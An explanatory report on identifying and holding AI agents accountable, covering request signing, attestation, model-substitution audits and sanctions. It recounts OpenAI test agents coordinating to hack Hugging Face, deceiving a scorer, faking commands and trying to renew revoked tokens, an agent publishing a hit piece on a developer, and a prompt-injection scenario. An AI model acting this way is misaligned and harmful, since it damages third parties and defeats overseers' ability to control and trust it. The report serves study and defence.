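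Even the basic identifiers are still rare in public. *A2A agent card*, a page by the website-auditing company Lumar, reported in July 2026 that Agent Cards were standard inside large companies' agent platforms, but that Lumar could not verify any publisher on the open web. Companies adopt the cards where they need their own agents to work together, and people outside those companies have yet to benefit.

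A law that forced every agent to register would be hard to enforce against people who run models at home, and would burden many who do no harm. Rules that make recipients check for a name are easier to enforce. A bank, for example, can refuse a large transfer from an agent without a recognised name. Such rules would be fair only if names were free and easy to get. Drake's draft requires registrars to provide the basic name at no charge, and any compulsory scheme should do the same.

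The case for compelling deployers to publish a complaints contact is stronger. Competition is unlikely to produce one, because the people who need it are usually not the deployer's customers. The requirement would not need a new registry or a new kind of legal person. A company whose agents spend money or write to strangers would have to add a line to a file and keep someone on duty to read the messages.

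## Whether a credential shows which system is acting

Suppose the café's supplier has looked up the firm that built the ordering helper and found its public key. An order arrives with a signature that matches. The supplier might take that signature as evidence for any of four claims:

- A particular key signed the request.
- A particular deployer vouches for that key.
- The software and model that the deployer described are the ones running.
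- The system is doing what its principal wants.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A fraudster can sign with a key that no deployer recognizes. A deployer can vouch for an agent and then switch it to a cheaper model without saying so. The right model can still be tricked by a web page into ordering the wrong thing.

### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets an automated visitor sign its requests to a website. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft, which an IETF working group is developing.

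Suppose the helper's maker owns `orderbot.example`, and the helper wants to read the supplier's price list:

1. The maker generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed path on `orderbot.example`.
2. The helper lists the parts of its request that the signature will cover. These must include the supplier's domain or the full address of the page, and also the address where the maker publishes its keys. The helper adds the current time, an expiry time and a short fingerprint of the public key.
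3. It signs all of this with the private key and sends the result in three extra lines of the request, called headers.
4. The supplier's server reads the maker's address from the request. So far this is only a claim, because a visitor can put any address there. The server downloads the key file from that address over an encrypted connection and picks the key with the matching fingerprint.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. It can store the keys, so later requests don't need another download.

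The request might look like this, with the fingerprint and signature shortened:

```text
GET /paper-cups HTTP/1.1
Host: cups.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://orderbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796637600; expires=1796637900;
                 keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=abc==
```

A successful check proves that someone with a key published at `orderbot.example` signed those parts of a request. It also shows that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key. Meunier and Major say that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The supplier has to know from some other source that the domain belongs to the helper's maker, because a fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain can also sign requests that pass the check.

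The signature gives no information about the software or the model. It may not identify a single instance either, because a maker can use the same key for all its agents.

A signature may not even be tied to a particular request. The one in the example covers the supplier's domain but not the page or the type of request. Someone who got hold of it could attach it to an order for two hundred boxes, and it would still pass until it expired, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent can prevent such reuse by also signing the page address, the type of request and a digest of the message. The draft leaves this optional because most automated visitors only read pages. The protocol lets a website ask for a signature that covers more, and a shop that accepts orders should insist on one that covers these details.

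A stolen key is harder to deal with because the draft provides no way to revoke it. The maker can remove the key from its file, but each website keeps accepting the key until the site refreshes its stored copy of that file. In the draft's example, a site may keep its copy for a day.

### How often websites accept a false identity

Few websites check who an agent is. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports a test of 698,214 websites using visits falsely labelled as coming from ChatGPT. 79.7 per cent of the sites let the visits through and 17.8 per cent stopped them. The sites that let them through could have detected the false label, because OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that its real agent uses. DataDome sells bot detection, so it benefits if these numbers alarm website owners.

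The result shows how many sites let an impostor in, but not how many it fooled, because site operators have little reason to check who is reading pages that are open to everyone. The test also doesn't show how many shops would have accepted an order from the same visitor.

Bots often impersonate AI agents. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of one of Meta's agents and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility*. In one case, what looked like hundreds of thousands of shoppers arriving from ChatGPT turned out to be bots copying product pages. A site that required ChatGPT's requests to be signed could have turned the bots away.

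### Checking what is running

Attestation is signed evidence of what software is running and on what machine. Companies already use it for ordinary programs. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a process with four main stages:

1. An administrator registers a name for the program, such as `spiffe://orderbot.example/order-helper`, and the properties that a process must have to receive that name. These might be the user account it runs under and the location of its file.
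2. A SPIRE component on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it sends an identity document that the server checks with Amazon.
3. When the program asks for its identity, the component asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
4. If the properties match the registration, the program receives a private key and a certificate for its name.

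The certificate lasts an hour by default, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. A thief who copies the key can impersonate the program only until the certificate expires. SPIRE can issue a signed token instead of a certificate, but SPIFFE advises avoiding tokens where possible because an attacker who intercepts one can reuse it.

This is good evidence that a registered program is running on a registered machine, but weaker evidence about the model. Replacing the weights file doesn't change the program's user account or location, so the program still gets its certificate. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026), an industry paper, lists among its threats an attacker swapping the approved model for another while the agent keeps its credentials.

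The paper's remedy is to tie the identity to a hash of the code and the model. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Someone with authority signs a manifest listing the approved model's hash and version. A high-risk agent's code runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to tamper with. The processor creates a private key there and signs a statement linking that key to a measurement of the loaded software. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential. If the evidence is missing or doesn't match the manifest, the agent loses access to high-impact actions.

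An outsider who accepts this credential has to trust the chip maker, the attestation service and whoever signed the manifest. The hash shows only that the model is the approved one, not that it deserved approval.

In the café example, the ordering helper's maker rents its model from another company. The maker can attest to its own code, but only the other company can attest to the weights, which are on that company's servers.

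### What happens when the weights change, multiply or move

A name and a hash respond differently to the same event.

| Event | The SPIFFE name | Attestation with a hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The company updates the weights | Stays the same | Fails until someone signs a manifest for the new weights |
| The company starts ten copies | All ten can share it | All ten pass, with the same hash |
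| The company moves the agent to another registered machine | Stays the same | Passes after a fresh check, with a new key |
| A thief copies the weights to an outside machine | The company's server refuses to issue it | The hash still matches, so the service must also check whose machine it is |

The name is stable by design. Diagrid, a software vendor, says that a SPIFFE ID should stay the same when the software restarts, moves or expands to ten copies. An early draft on agent logins at the IETF (2026) likewise relies on a stable identifier for permissions and audit records.

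If ten copies of an agent share a name, a log can't show which of them placed an order. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each running instance to have its own identity, with the code and model versions recorded beside it. After an update, the name stays the same and the recorded version changes. Recording the version would also fix a weakness in McGuinness's draft, which relies on the company to report a change of model.

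The timing of the check also matters. Another IETF draft (2026) has a machine collect evidence when it first requests an agent's credential and at each renewal. With one-hour certificates, someone who swapped the model just after a renewal might have most of an hour before the next check. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes checking again at every critical operation, which closes the gap but adds work to each operation.

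The thief's copy can't easily pass as the company's agent, but it answers questions and runs tasks as well as the original does. Credentials don't stop it from dealing with people who don't ask for them.

### Telling which model is answering

When a provider offers no attestation, a customer can only study the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that nothing in an ordinary exchange proves which model produced them, and a provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model. Earlier research found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the original weights.

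Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give similar answers, but a model that says "petrichor" where others say "lavender" tends to say it again. Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then scored new answers against those counts:

```text
score = sum of log( (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V) )
```

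For each new answer, *n* is how often the model gave that answer before, *N* is how many times Parikh had asked the model the question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers given across all the models. The 0.1 stops a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. The model with the highest score is the best match.

The method identified the right model 28 per cent of the time with five answers, 92.5 per cent with 40 and 98.4 per cent with 96. Guessing would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction from the deployer, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

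Parikh then tested 96 live services offering 13 open models, for $7.20 in total, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the others, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, matched Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies also gave its name as Gemma, and the token counts on its bills matched Gemma's. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. Another mismatch probably came from a provider turning off the model's reasoning, and Parikh could not settle the remaining two.

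Token counts helped there as supporting evidence, but they are a poor test on their own. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports a test based on them that worked perfectly during development but recognised only half of the eligible related pairs in new data.

Parikh's method always picks one of the models it knows, so it would match an unfamiliar model to the most similar one. It also assumes that a provider handles the test questions like any other request. A provider that recognised them could send them to the genuine model and all other requests to the substitute.

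### Providers that switch models some of the time

A provider might substitute a cheaper model on only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that works when the auditor has the advertised model's weights. The auditor uses them to measure how surprising each answer would be coming from the advertised model. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for that overall shift. It then counts the answers that still look unusual.

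Across 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. With 200 requests, it caught a one-in-ten substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught none, even with 400 requests.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that switch models partway through a conversation, answering the first four messages with the model the customer paid for and the rest with a cheaper one. In an eight-message conversation, this cuts the reseller's costs by 52 to 61 per cent, because later messages include the whole conversation so far and therefore cost more to answer.

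The cheaper model imitates the style of the earlier replies, which makes it harder to spot. A text classifier detected DeepSeek substituted for Claude Sonnet 97 per cent of the time in separate conversations, but only 72 per cent after a switch. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, detection fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

Honest providers can also fail these tests. Tian asked models for random numbers and coin flips, then compared the answers with ones from fresh conversations. After a long conversation, this test wrongly flagged the real Sonnet 28 per cent of the time and the real Gemma every time. The digit Gemma gave most often had changed from 3 to 7. Asking a model its name was useless, as DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64 per cent of fresh conversations.

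Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model several times and checking whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. This gave false alarms 5.6 per cent of the time and caught 81 per cent of substitutions after four replies, at a cost of about 45 cents for Sonnet. But the customer needs access to the official model and must use the same settings as the reseller.

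### Telling a model from what an agent does

A shop usually sees an agent's actions but not its conversation. Three studies show that an agent's actions can also reveal which model it runs on. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents six set tasks and recorded how they checked their work and recovered from failures. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded browsing agents' clicks, scrolling and timing. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require an attacking agent to write a short text, such as a record of a change, before it can reach its goal.

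| Study | Models | Correct identification | In harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | 91 to 99% | About 80% when some models were unknown |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 | Up to 96% for the easiest model, 45% for the hardest | Near chance when the agent software changed |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 15 | 90 to 92% | Agents told to give a false name still left useful evidence in their writing |

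The figures aren't directly comparable because Lugoloobi and colleagues use F1, which falls with both missed and false matches, while the 80 per cent from Wang and colleagues is an average of performance on known and unknown models.

The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on one harness and tested it on another, the classifier did little better than guessing. Training it on both brought the score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. Pasquini and colleagues could also identify the harness itself, picking the right one out of four in 92 per cent of runs.

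This is useful to a victim such as Hugging Face, which had to investigate an attack by agents that carried no identifier. But it would have narrowed the search only to a model, which anyone with access could have used to launch the attack. None of these methods can distinguish the café's ordering helper from another customer's agent running on the same model and harness.

The same techniques work against people who want their agents to reveal as little as possible. A shop could infer the model from an agent's clicks without asking, and a malicious site could do the same to choose an attack known to work on that model. Random delays between clicks hid the model at first, but a classifier trained on delayed clicks regained most of its accuracy.

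With these error rates, the methods are better suited to audits than to deciding whether to accept an order. An auditor can repeat a test and look for other evidence, as Parikh did. A shop that turned away every agent whose behaviour didn't match its stated model would regularly refuse honest customers. Wang and colleagues describe their results as behavioural evidence, not attestation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, mentions earlier work that evaluated trusted execution environments as a way to verify which model a provider runs.

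### A misled agent with a valid credential

Suppose the ordering helper has every credential described so far. While comparing products, it reads a page with hidden text telling any AI that sees it to order two hundred boxes, and it obeys, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. The order carries a genuine signature, the maker still vouches for the key, and attestation confirms the approved code and weights, even though the helper is not doing what the café owner wants.

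The credential is still valid because nothing it covers has changed. The hash describes files the maker approved before the helper started work, and the hostile text arrived later, in the ordinary web pages the helper has to read to do its job. More frequent checks wouldn't help, because the software would pass every time. DataDome makes the same point about compromised agents in general, and says attackers have used ChatGPT's and Perplexity's own systems to attack websites. A signature on that traffic could have been genuine.

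The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that a credential could also state what the agent intends to do, such as process an invoice, so that services can refuse anything else. This could help if separate software wrote the statement from the user's original request, because a misled agent that writes its own can state a harmless purpose and still send the wrong order.

Logs help people find out afterwards what happened. The paper recommends recording the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the permissions it used, the result of any attestation, and a shared number that links related events across several agents. It also recommends making the records tamper-evident, so that a hijacked agent can't alter them undetected. For the café, the shared number could connect the helper's order to the assistant's request. But the list doesn't include the text that the agent read, and without it an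 investigator might see that the helper ordered too many boxes and never learn why. Keeping that text would make the cause easier to find, but would reduce the privacy of whoever wrote or requested it.

Narrow permissions, such as the order limits in a detailed delegation token, reduce the damage. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that handles invoices may make a payment only if it is acting for someone in the accounts team, the amount is 5,000 or less, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is low. Once an agent has handled sensitive data, a service can also block it from contacting outside systems until someone clears it, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract the data using hostile text.

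A misled agent can still do harm within such limits. It could pay an approved supplier 4,900 for goods that nobody ordered, and again the next day. The paper also recommends watching for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in payments to one supplier, and requiring a person to approve each payment once such a pattern appears.

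## Whether an address makes anyone answer for harm

Even if every system involved in the wrong order had a valid credential, the café owner would still have two hundred boxes of cups from a supplier she had ruled out. Someone has to take them back or pay for them. Getting from the harm to that remedy takes six steps, and an identifier helps far more with some than with others.

| Step | In the café | Does an identifier for the agent help? |
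|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | The boxes arrive | No |
| Attribute it | Someone connects the order to the ordering helper and the assistant | Yes, this is its main use |
| Reach someone | A complaint gets to the firm that built the helper | Only if it leads to a working channel |
| Stop the system | The assistant places no more orders | Yes, it shows which system to stop |
| Decide fault | An investigator finds out where twenty became two hundred | Partly, because it leads to the right logs |
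| Compensate | The supplier takes the boxes back, or someone pays | Only if it leads to someone with money |

The steps don't have to happen in this order. A company under attack will usually stop the attacker first and find out later who it was.

### Seven hundred agents and one company

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected a break-in by OpenAI's agents and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking another company. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

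After that, the authorities had no trouble reaching OpenAI. The company received the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) on 4 August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

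California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state's suit accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show which agent led the attack, because the alleged fault lies in how the company ran its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the suit yet.

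OpenAI was easy for the state to find because it is a registered company and had already said the agents were its own. Much of what the state knows also comes from the company. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions in testing when, by OpenAI's own account to the state, the company lost control of its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. If a company kept quiet, or never learned what its agents had done, outsiders would again have to match network traffic against logs they can't see.

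The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as one violation, the two companies would owe $3.5 million between them, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. Civil penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

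### How METR told the agents apart

The figure of 700 comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages anyway, on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

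The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent run. The agents had made up their own names for the board, so the investigators traced messages to the runs that wrote and read them. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although many transcripts had small gaps.

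This was slow and expensive compared with looking up an ID. The team used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI supplied free, and relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes. It also had to allow for false records, because at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, showed an agent running one command while appearing to run another. All the examples the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

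Instance IDs would have made the counting much easier. Links to ancestors and descendants would have shown less. OpenAI's experiments had launched these agents in parallel, so even a complete record of those links would have shown hundreds of unconnected siblings. The agents organised themselves afterwards by message. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work that traced back to that coordinator. To find the coordinator, an investigator would need a record of which agents sent instructions to which.

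It is less clear that anyone needed to single out the coordinator. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. With participation that high, the model and the test conditions probably explain the attack better than any one agent's choices do. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model. This cut off no customers, because OpenAI had never intended to release it.

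### A named agent with an unknown operator

In some ways, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 was easier to address than OpenAI's agents. It called itself MJ Rathbun and had a blog and a GitHub account, which it had used to submit the code that Shambaugh rejected. It replied to people who wrote to it and published an apology, but none of this revealed who was running it.

In follow-up posts to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, asked the agent's owner to come forward, anonymously if necessary. He suggested that the owner prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This home-made credential shows that someone controls an account but not who they are.

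The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator also said they had mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, had not read the attack before it went online, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh could not verify this account. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

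Switching companies in this way would make it harder to trace an agent through a model provider's logs, the method Chocron and colleagues propose. An investigator would have to ask each provider whether its model had read the planted text. One match could still reveal an account, but that company's logs would show only part of the agent's activity.

The agent's public name did help in judging who was at fault. Shambaugh and a reader could reconstruct its activity on GitHub because it did everything there under one account. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that it had acted without instructions, 20 per cent that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human had only pretended to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, but he would have had much less to base them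 on without a single lasting account.

To find the operator's real name, Shambaugh told Weiss (2026) in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and perhaps continue from there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* identifies neither the operator nor the model. Even if an address had led him to the operator, Shambaugh might not have had a claim for compensation, because he does not think the post was libellous. In his view, the untrue parts did little damage, and the damaging parts would have been fair speech from a human.

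The agent stopped soon after Shambaugh asked its operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account went inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that there would be a public record of what had happened.

A second AI error in the same affair had a very different outcome. The news site Ars Technica covered the story in an article that attributed several AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site took the article down and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised publicly. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the site and the reporter had reputations to protect. Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent, which anybody could edit, copy or restart under another name.

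### Why cheap new names defeat sanctions

Banning MJ Rathbun from GitHub would have inconvenienced its operator very little. The operator could have set up a new account in a few minutes and used the same files to produce much the same agent. Leibo and colleagues warn about this lack of "identity friction".

An agent can exploit names that are easy to get in two ways. It can use them one after another, dropping each when its reputation goes bad, like the owner of a phoenix company. It can also use many at once, for example to write a thousand favourable reviews of itself. This is called a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with many personalities. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network of computers can't reliably prevent the attack except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly the participants'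 computing resources are matched.

Douceur's result implies that agents can't police each other through ratings alone if one operator can create most of the raters. The registries described earlier address this by making names scarce, for instance by requiring a separate chip for each. Another approach is to treat every newcomer with caution. A shop could limit new agents to $50 an order until they have completed ten orders without trouble, so an agent that abandoned its name would face the limit again. This would also restrict honest newcomers. A helper that runs for a few seconds could never build up a record of its own, so it would have to rely on the record of the agent or company that started it.

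Rules about new agents also need a definition of "new". Leibo and colleagues describe a technical one, under which an agent is new if it starts from default settings, carries over no memory and has its own keys. An operator under sanction can easily make an agent that meets these conditions. Leibo and colleagues therefore ask whether such operators should be allowed to create new agents at all, and suggest that any they do create could start on probation. Probation only works if the registry knows who the operator is. MJ Rathbun's successor, for example, could be put on probation only if somebody knew it was the successor.

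### How much has to be at stake

Whether a sanction deters someone depends on a simple comparison:

```text
chance of getting caught × what is lost > what is gained
```

Suppose an agent can make $500 by cheating a supplier and has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. Cheating pays on average if getting caught would cost the agent less than $2,500, because 20 per cent of $2,500 is $500. That cost includes any fines, returned money and lost future business.

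An identifier mainly affects the chance of getting caught. If better records raised that chance to 50 per cent, a loss of just over $1,000 would be enough to deter cheating. But if the only penalty is losing a name that costs $50 to replace, cheating pays even when the agent is certain to get caught.

Copying can also make a deposit too small to deter cheating. Suppose an agent has put up $3,000, which is enough to deter it from cheating once. It then starts ten helpers that share the deposit. Each makes $500 by cheating and has an independent 20 per cent chance of getting caught. The chance that at least one gets caught is about 89 per cent, but the agent can lose the deposit only once, so the expected loss is about $2,680, against a gain of $5,000. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of helpers, so somebody has to be able to count them.

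The condition fails if the agent doesn't care about the loss. A $2,500 penalty won't deter a system that places no value on money, however likely it is to be caught. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AIs without property have nothing to lose, and that giving them property would make it possible to deter them. This argument assumes that an AI would try to protect its property.

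METR's investigation offers some evidence about what agents try to protect. On the message board, agents often volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the others. Some tried to recruit agents with little of their budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it could no longer score anyway, and that its sacrifice would save hundreds. This might mean that the agents valued the group's success above their own, as in the case of the twins who share a goal. But the recruiters picked agents that had little to lose, so the simple comparison would predict the same behaviour.

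The agents also responded to a penalty that did not exist. They had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The belief did not stop them from cheating, but it led them to spend days looking for ways to deceive the scorer or alter the records. Their attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, since they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

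These agents were pursuing a test score rather than money, so the result may not carry over to commercial agents. It suggests that penalties for AI agents are dangerous unless the agents cannot change the evidence. Under NIST's principles, an agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions, but penalties would give agents another reason to try.

If an agent is indifferent to penalties, a penalty has to fall on someone who isn't, usually the deployer or the principal. The same is true when an agent makes an honest mistake. The café's ordering helper gained nothing from ordering two hundred boxes, so there was no gain for a penalty to outweigh. Making its developer pay could still lead to better testing.

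Sanctions can also serve purposes other than deterrence, such as taking a faulty AI out of service or giving it feedback so that it does better, according to Leibo and colleagues. For a system like MJ Rathbun, correcting it may be equivalent to replacing it. When asked whether someone could simply have told the agent to behave, Shambaugh told Weiss that changing its core personality would make it a different entity, which would be the same as shutting it down and starting another.

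### Stopping what is already running

Revoking a credential is the quickest sanction against most agents, but it is slower than it sounds. Somebody has to notice the harm and contact the issuer, the issuer has to cancel the credential, and notice of the cancellation has to reach every service that accepts it.

The last delay is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the café owner withdraws her permission at noon, and the ordering helper received a five-minute token at 11:58. A marketplace that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept the helper's orders until 12:03. At one order every ten seconds, the helper can place 18 orders after she withdraws permission. A token that lasts for months would allow so many orders that its expiry time sets no practical limit.

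Checking every order with the issuer would close the gap, but it would carry the same privacy and outage risks as a central list of approved agents. A sensible compromise is to check only actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and rely on short-lived tokens for the rest.

Helpers that are already running make revocation harder. The token server can cancel their tokens along with the assistant's only if it has a record of them. A helper may also hold a credential for another service, and the café owner's decision doesn't affect that credential.

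Losing its credential doesn't stop an agent from running. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of OpenAI's agents were still working. According to METR, one found that its token had expired and thought about making a new one. Another took the errors for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. A third told the others on the message board that the credential no longer worked.

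Hugging Face also had to contact Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working through a machine that one of Modal's customers rented. So a victim may need a channel to companies that neither built nor deployed the agents. The lockout protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI says agents later broke into more of its systems.

The attack had slowed before the lockout. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR identified. The investigators think some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. So the largest drop in activity seems to have come from ending the agents' processes rather than cancelling their credentials.

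A deployer should first block new helpers, then end the running ones and revoke their credentials. If it ends the café's three helpers but leaves the assistant running, the assistant can start three more. The deployer should then check that the helpers have stopped, since some coding agents have reported stopping a task that was still running. These steps don't cancel an order that a supplier has already shipped.

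### A channel for disputes about a purchase

When AI agents make a deal, the buyer and seller need some way to settle any dispute over it. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger. The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol* reports that the two organisations want to solve a problem with agreements between agents, which today typically have no terms that anyone can verify, no defined jurisdiction and no clear path to recourse. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the protocol as an open standard meant to make legal terms easy to find and check and to connect them to a particular transaction.

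In the café case, the purchasing assistant or its helper might have read the supplier's terms before ordering, and the order could have included a link to them. The terms might set how long a buyer has to return a mistaken order, which law applies and who decides a dispute. The owner and the supplier would then know where to take their dispute, even if they still disagreed about whose authority the helper had used. They might settle it without finding out which agent made the mistake.

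The organisations behind the protocol cite a projection that AI agents could handle 90 per cent of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion. They have an interest in a high estimate, but even far fewer purchases would produce many disputes over sums too small to justify going to court.

Arbitration normally requires both sides to have agreed to it, so it works much better between a buyer and a seller than between strangers. An owner could also object that she never authorised her agent to accept an arbitration clause, and someone would first have to decide whether the agent had that power. A delegation token listing the terms an agent may accept would help answer that question.

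Hugging Face had no arbitration agreement with the agents that broke into it. Shambaugh had not agreed to any terms with MJ Rathbun's operator either, so if he had wanted to pursue the matter, he would have had to find out the operator's name and then go to court.
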